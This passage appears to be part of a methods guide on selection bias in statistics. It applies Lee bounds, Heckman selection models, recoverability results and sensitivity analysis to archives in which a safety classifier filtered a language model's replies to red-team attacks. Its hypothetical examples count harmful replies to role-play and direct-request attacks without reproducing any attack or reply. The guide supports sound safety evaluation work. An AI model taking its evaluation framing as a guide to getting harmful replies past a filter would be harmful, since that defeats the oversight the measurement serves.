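Lee studied a randomised trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Researchers see wages only for people who have jobs, and the programme itself affected who had one. After four years, about 61% of the treated group and 57% of the control group had a recorded wage, so Lee trimmed 6.8% of the treated group's wages. This gave bounds on the effect of about −2% and +9%. Worst-case bounds on the same data ran from −0.75 to 0.80 on a logarithmic scale.

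The narrower range includes zero, but it rules out the effect that useless training would have had. Lee calculated that such training would have lowered participants' wages by about 5.8%, because of the work experience they missed. A drop that large is below the lower bound, even after allowing for sampling error.

At week 90 the range was only 4.2% to 4.3%, although 54% of people had no recorded wage. The width of the range depends on the difference between the shares of records kept in the two groups, not on how many records are missing. When the shares are nearly equal, almost nothing is trimmed, so the range is narrow.

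#### When the filter can move both ways

The shares kept can also be equal when the exposure causes some records to be kept and others to be lost. Lee gives the example of job counselling that helps some people into work and persuades others to go back to school. A new system prompt could make the filter keep more refusals but miss harmful replies written in a new style. In general, data on the exposure, the outcome and retention cannot test the assumption that the exposure affects retention in only one direction. If the shares kept are equal, Lee suggests comparing the two kept groups on characteristics fixed before the exposure, such as the topic of the attack. A difference would be evidence against the assumption, but similar groups would not prove it.

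Without the assumption, the range of possible effects is much wider. In the example, the filter discarded 200 replies under the new prompt, so up to 200 of the 600 kept under the old one might have no kept counterpart. Likewise, up to 400 of the 800 kept under the new prompt might have none. The always-kept group could be as small as 400, and its harm rate could be 0% to 45% under the old prompt and 0% to 80% under the new one. The effect could be anywhere from −45 to +80 percentage points. If the shares kept under the two prompts had added up to 100% or less, this method would not have ruled out any effect size.

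*Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) extends trimming to outcomes that aren't single numbers, but it keeps the one-direction assumption.

#### Making the range narrower

Trimming within groups can raise the lower bound. Suppose half of the attacks under each prompt were role-play and half were direct requests, and the filter kept 300 replies of each type under the old prompt and 400 of each under the new one. Among replies to role-play attacks, 150 of the 300 and 280 of the 400 were harmful. Among replies to direct requests, 30 of the 300 and 40 of the 400 were harmful. To find the lower bound, the evaluator trims 100 of the new prompt's replies of each type, removing harmful ones first. Only 40 of the direct replies were harmful, so the trimming removes 140 harmful replies in total and leaves 180, instead of the 120 left by trimming without groups. The lower bound on the overall effect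 rises from −10 points to zero, and the effect on role-play attacks alone must be at least +10 points.

In simulations with many small groups and some extreme outcomes, *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) found that trimming each group separately gave unstable bounds, while a pooled version remained stable. Dividing records into a few broad topics is therefore probably safer than using hundreds of narrow ones.

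Only some conclusions still hold after trimming. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, the treated group had fewer results to score than the control group. On one task, the estimated effect was −4.96, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34, so its sign was not in doubt. On another, treated participants seemed 15 percentage points more likely to reach a threshold of 20, but after the researchers trimmed 29.3% of the control results, the effect could be anywhere from −10 to +31 points. They also describe the one-direction assumption as "less clear-cut" for that task.

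The range shrinks to a single number if the outcome of the discarded replies is known. Suppose every discarded reply was a refusal, and therefore harmless. Under the new prompt, the model answered 800 attacks and gave harmful replies to 320 of them. Under the old prompt, it would have refused 200 of those 800 and given harmful replies to 180. The effect for those attacks is (320 − 180)/800, or +17.5 points. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) derives this result and shows that, in such cases, the naive comparison (+10 here) can't be larger than the true effect.

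### Weights and regression from recorded features

An evaluator who wants one number instead of a range can try to weight the kept records using each record's estimated chance of being kept. After a random audit, these chances are known by design, but when the discarded records are gone, a model has to estimate them from features such as topic, prompt length and attacker.

The archive alone isn't enough to fit a model of which records were kept, because it contains no discarded records. Kundu and colleagues therefore require outside information, either individual records from a random sample of the population or summary totals. A red team may still have a list of every attack it sent, which is better than either, even if the replies are gone.

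The evaluator can instead use the same information in a regression. This means fitting a model on the kept records to predict harm from their features, then averaging its predictions over all the attacks. Both methods assume that the harm labels are missing at random given these features, which requires that no unmeasured cause aff/ects both retention and harm.

This assumption held in the earlier example where retention depended only on whether the attack was role-play or a direct request. It fails if the same attacks go through Model X's classifier, which flags 80% of harmful replies and 20% of harmless ones:

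| | Role-play | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful replies kept | 640 | 160 |
| Harmless replies kept | 240 | 1,560 |
| Harm rate among kept replies | 72.7% | 9.3% |
| True harm rate | 40% | 2.5% |

Weighting by type gives 0.2 × 72.7% + 0.8 × 9.3% = 22.0%. This is closer to the true value than 30.8%, but more than half of the error remains, and nothing in the archive would reveal it.

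In the arithmetic study of written reasoning, Pan and Pan had the discarded records, so they could check how well reweighting worked. GLM-5.3's compliance rate was 58.1% on problems it had solved and 50.7% on all of them. They estimated the chance of solving each problem from its number of operations and reweighted the solved ones. A logistic model lowered the estimate to 56.4%, removing only 23% of the gap, and estimating the chance separately for each number of operations lowered it to 55.5%, removing 34%. The weights in the logistic analysis looked fine, with an effective sample size of 472 for the 515 solved problems. The adjustment fell short because problems with the same number of operations still differed in ways that affected both correctness and compliance.

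### Heckman's two equations

A model that the economist James Heckman published in 1979 tries to correct for causes that nobody recorded. For a severity score, it consists of two equations:

severity = β × exposure + contribution of recorded features + U

retention score = γ × exposure + contribution of recorded features + V

The archive keeps a reply if its retention score is at least zero. U stands for everything unrecorded that affects severity, and V for everything unrecorded that affects retention. If something unrecorded makes replies both more severe and more likely to be kept, U and V are positively correlated, and the average U is higher among kept replies than among all replies.

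The standard version assumes that U and V follow a joint normal distribution. If V has a standard deviation of 1, then for replies with the same exposure and features

average U among kept replies = ρσ × φ(c) / Φ(c)

where ρ is the correlation between U and V, σ is the standard deviation of U, and Φ(c) is the share kept. φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at the same point. Suppose ρσ is 1. Kept replies are then 0.64 points too severe on average when the filter keeps 60% of them, and 0.35 points too severe when it keeps 80%. A new prompt that raised the share kept from 60% to 80% would therefore appear to lower severity by 0.29 points even if it had no effect.

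The evaluator estimates c for each attack by fitting the retention equation to all attacks, kept and discarded. The evaluator then adds φ(c)/Φ(c) to a regression on the kept replies, where its coefficient estimates ρσ.

With two prompts and no other features, this extra variable takes only two values, 0.64 and 0.35, one for each prompt, so the regression can't separate the prompt's effect on severity from the effect of selection. Adding features that appear in both equations helps only because φ(c)/Φ(c) is slightly curved, so the estimate depends on the assumption of normality. A more credible approach uses a variable that affects retention but has no direct effect on severity.

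#### Why such a variable is hard to find

Almost everything in a model log that predicts retention could also affect the reply. This includes topic, prompt length, language, attacker and model version, so none of them can be assumed to affect retention alone. A backlog in the review queue looks more promising, though it could also be linked to the replies if backlogs build up when a new attack is spreading. Lee had the same problem when studying the Job Corps training program, where sex, race, education and criminal record predicted who had a job but could also have affected wages.

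The best candidates are storage accidents, or a classifier threshold that the company happened to vary at random. A company that planned to randomise its threshold for this purpose could have kept a random holdout instead, which needs no model.

If the evaluator finds such a variable, it can also narrow the worst-case bounds without assuming normal distributions. Suppose software sent replies at random to two servers with different storage limits. One kept 60% of its replies, and 25% of those were harmful, so between 15% and 55% of all the replies it received were harmful. The other kept 80%, and 10% of those were harmful, so its range is 8% to 28%. Because the replies were assigned at random, both servers received the same mix, and the true rate must lie between 15% and 28%. Manski notes that if the two ranges had not overlapped, the assumption that both servers received the same mix would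 have been wrong.

*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes one method that works without such a variable and compares several others by simulation. In one test, Lee's bounds were very wide but consistently contained the true value. Honoré and Hu's method gave much tighter bounds that never contained it, because its model of the selection process was wrong.

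### When recovery is possible at all

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, asked what an analyst can recover without assumptions such as normality. The analyst draws a causal diagram that includes whether a record was kept. The analyst can then recover each model's harm rate from the kept records alone if and only if the diagram implies that, among records from the same model, harm is unrelated to whether a record was kept.

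| What affects retention | Each model's harm rate | Odds ratio between models |
|---|---|---|
| Only which model ran | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Only whether the reply was harmful | Not recoverable | Recoverable |
| Both | Not recoverable | Not recoverable in general |

If a full disk destroys a random 90% of one model's logs, that case belongs in the first row. The last row describes the classifier in the example of Models X and Y.

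"Not recoverable" means no method will work, however many records there are, unless the analyst adds assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by building two populations that produce identical archives. In one, half of all replies are harmful, and the filter keeps 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. In the other, 80% are harmful, and the filter keeps harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. In both archives, 80% of replies are harmful.

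Outside data can make recovery possible. The analyst needs a set of variables that appear in the archive, and outside data that cover those variables and the exposure for all records. Among records with the same exposure and the same values of these variables, harm must be unrelated to retention. The analyst can then group records by these values, take a model's harm rate in the archive within each group, and average the rates using that model's true mix of groups. The same calculation worked for role-play and direct requests when the archive kept replies by type. The variables don't have to include every direct cause of retention, as long as they block the paths that connect retention to harm. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) develops a regression method from this idea.

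Variables that the exposure can change need extra care. If one model tends to have longer conversations, and length affects harm, the evaluator should average over each model's own mix of lengths. Using one pooled mix for both would remove part of the difference between the models.

*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) applies these results to a diagram of women's employment and wages, the kind of problem for which economists use Heckman's model. It finds that the selection bias can't be removed using the diagram alone. The correction has to come from the assumptions Heckman's model adds about the shape of the equations.

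An analyst who limits a claim to the kept records still needs a causal diagram. Rohde and Hazlett show that estimating an effect for those records requires a subset of the assumptions needed to extend it to the full population, but even these can be hard to satisfy. The analyst draws the diagram from knowledge of the filter, and each arrow left out is an assumption that one variable does not directly affect another.

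### How different the discards would have to be

When nobody can establish which assumptions are true, an evaluator can use sensitivity analysis to examine how wrong those assumptions would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

Suppose Model X is claimed to be more dangerous than Model Y because, after equal numbers of attacks, the archive holds 800 harmful replies from Model X and 400 from Model Y. If none of Model X's discarded replies were harmful, the claim would fail if more than 4.4% of Model Y's were. If 10% of Model X's were harmful, Model Y's figure would have to exceed 12.5%. These thresholds are hard to judge directly, but in every case the claim fails only if the classifier caught less than half as large a share of harmful replies for Model Y as for Model X. People who know the classifier can say whether that is plausible, and they may be able to test it on labelled replies from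 similar models.

The opposite claim, based on harm rates of 30.8% and 45.7% in the archives, is more fragile. If the classifier catches harm equally well in both models but raises false alarms half as often on Model Y, that difference is enough to reverse the ranking.

An evaluator who does not know the total number of attacks can still find the true odds of harm by dividing the archive's odds by the retention ratio discussed earlier. If the evaluator is confident that the filter was between two and eight times as likely to keep a harmful reply as a harmless one, Model X's harm rate is between 5.3% and 18.2%.

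#### Using known averages

The range from two to eight is still a judgment. With many methods, the analyst must set a similar limit on how far the kept records may differ from the full set. Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, object that nobody can check such a limit without the missing data. Their method instead gives each kept record an unknown weight of zero or more and requires the weighted records to match averages known for the full set. It then searches for the weights that give the lowest and highest values of the target quantity.

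Suppose a counter recorded that Model X refused 8,500 of the 10,000 attacks, and no refusal in the archive is harmful. At most 1,500 replies can then be harmful, so the upper limit on the harm rate falls from 82% to 15%. The 800 harmful replies already counted set the lower limit at 8%. A known average narrows the range only if it is informative about harm. Knowing only that a fifth of the attacks were role-play would not narrow it, because the harm rate within each type of attack could still be anything.

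The method also assumes that every kind of record in the full set had some chance of being kept. It relies on this assumption to infer that if the archive has no harmful refusals, the full set had none either. If the filter always discarded replies that opened with a refusal and then gave dangerous instructions, the 15% limit would be wrong.

In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) address a case in which analysts know how some causes of selection are distributed in the full population but have only summary statistics for the rest. They criticise sensitivity limits as ad hoc and say these can make bounds too loose to be useful. Their method reweights the kept records by the known causes, then assumes the worst about the others. Suppose 60% of experts' attacks in an archive succeeded and 20% of novices' did, but nobody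 knows how many of the discarded attacks came from experts. The overall success rate can't be above 60%, whatever the mix. This holds only if success is unrelated to retention among attackers with the same experience. The method therefore can't give a valid limit for Model X's archive, where the classifier responds to harm itself.
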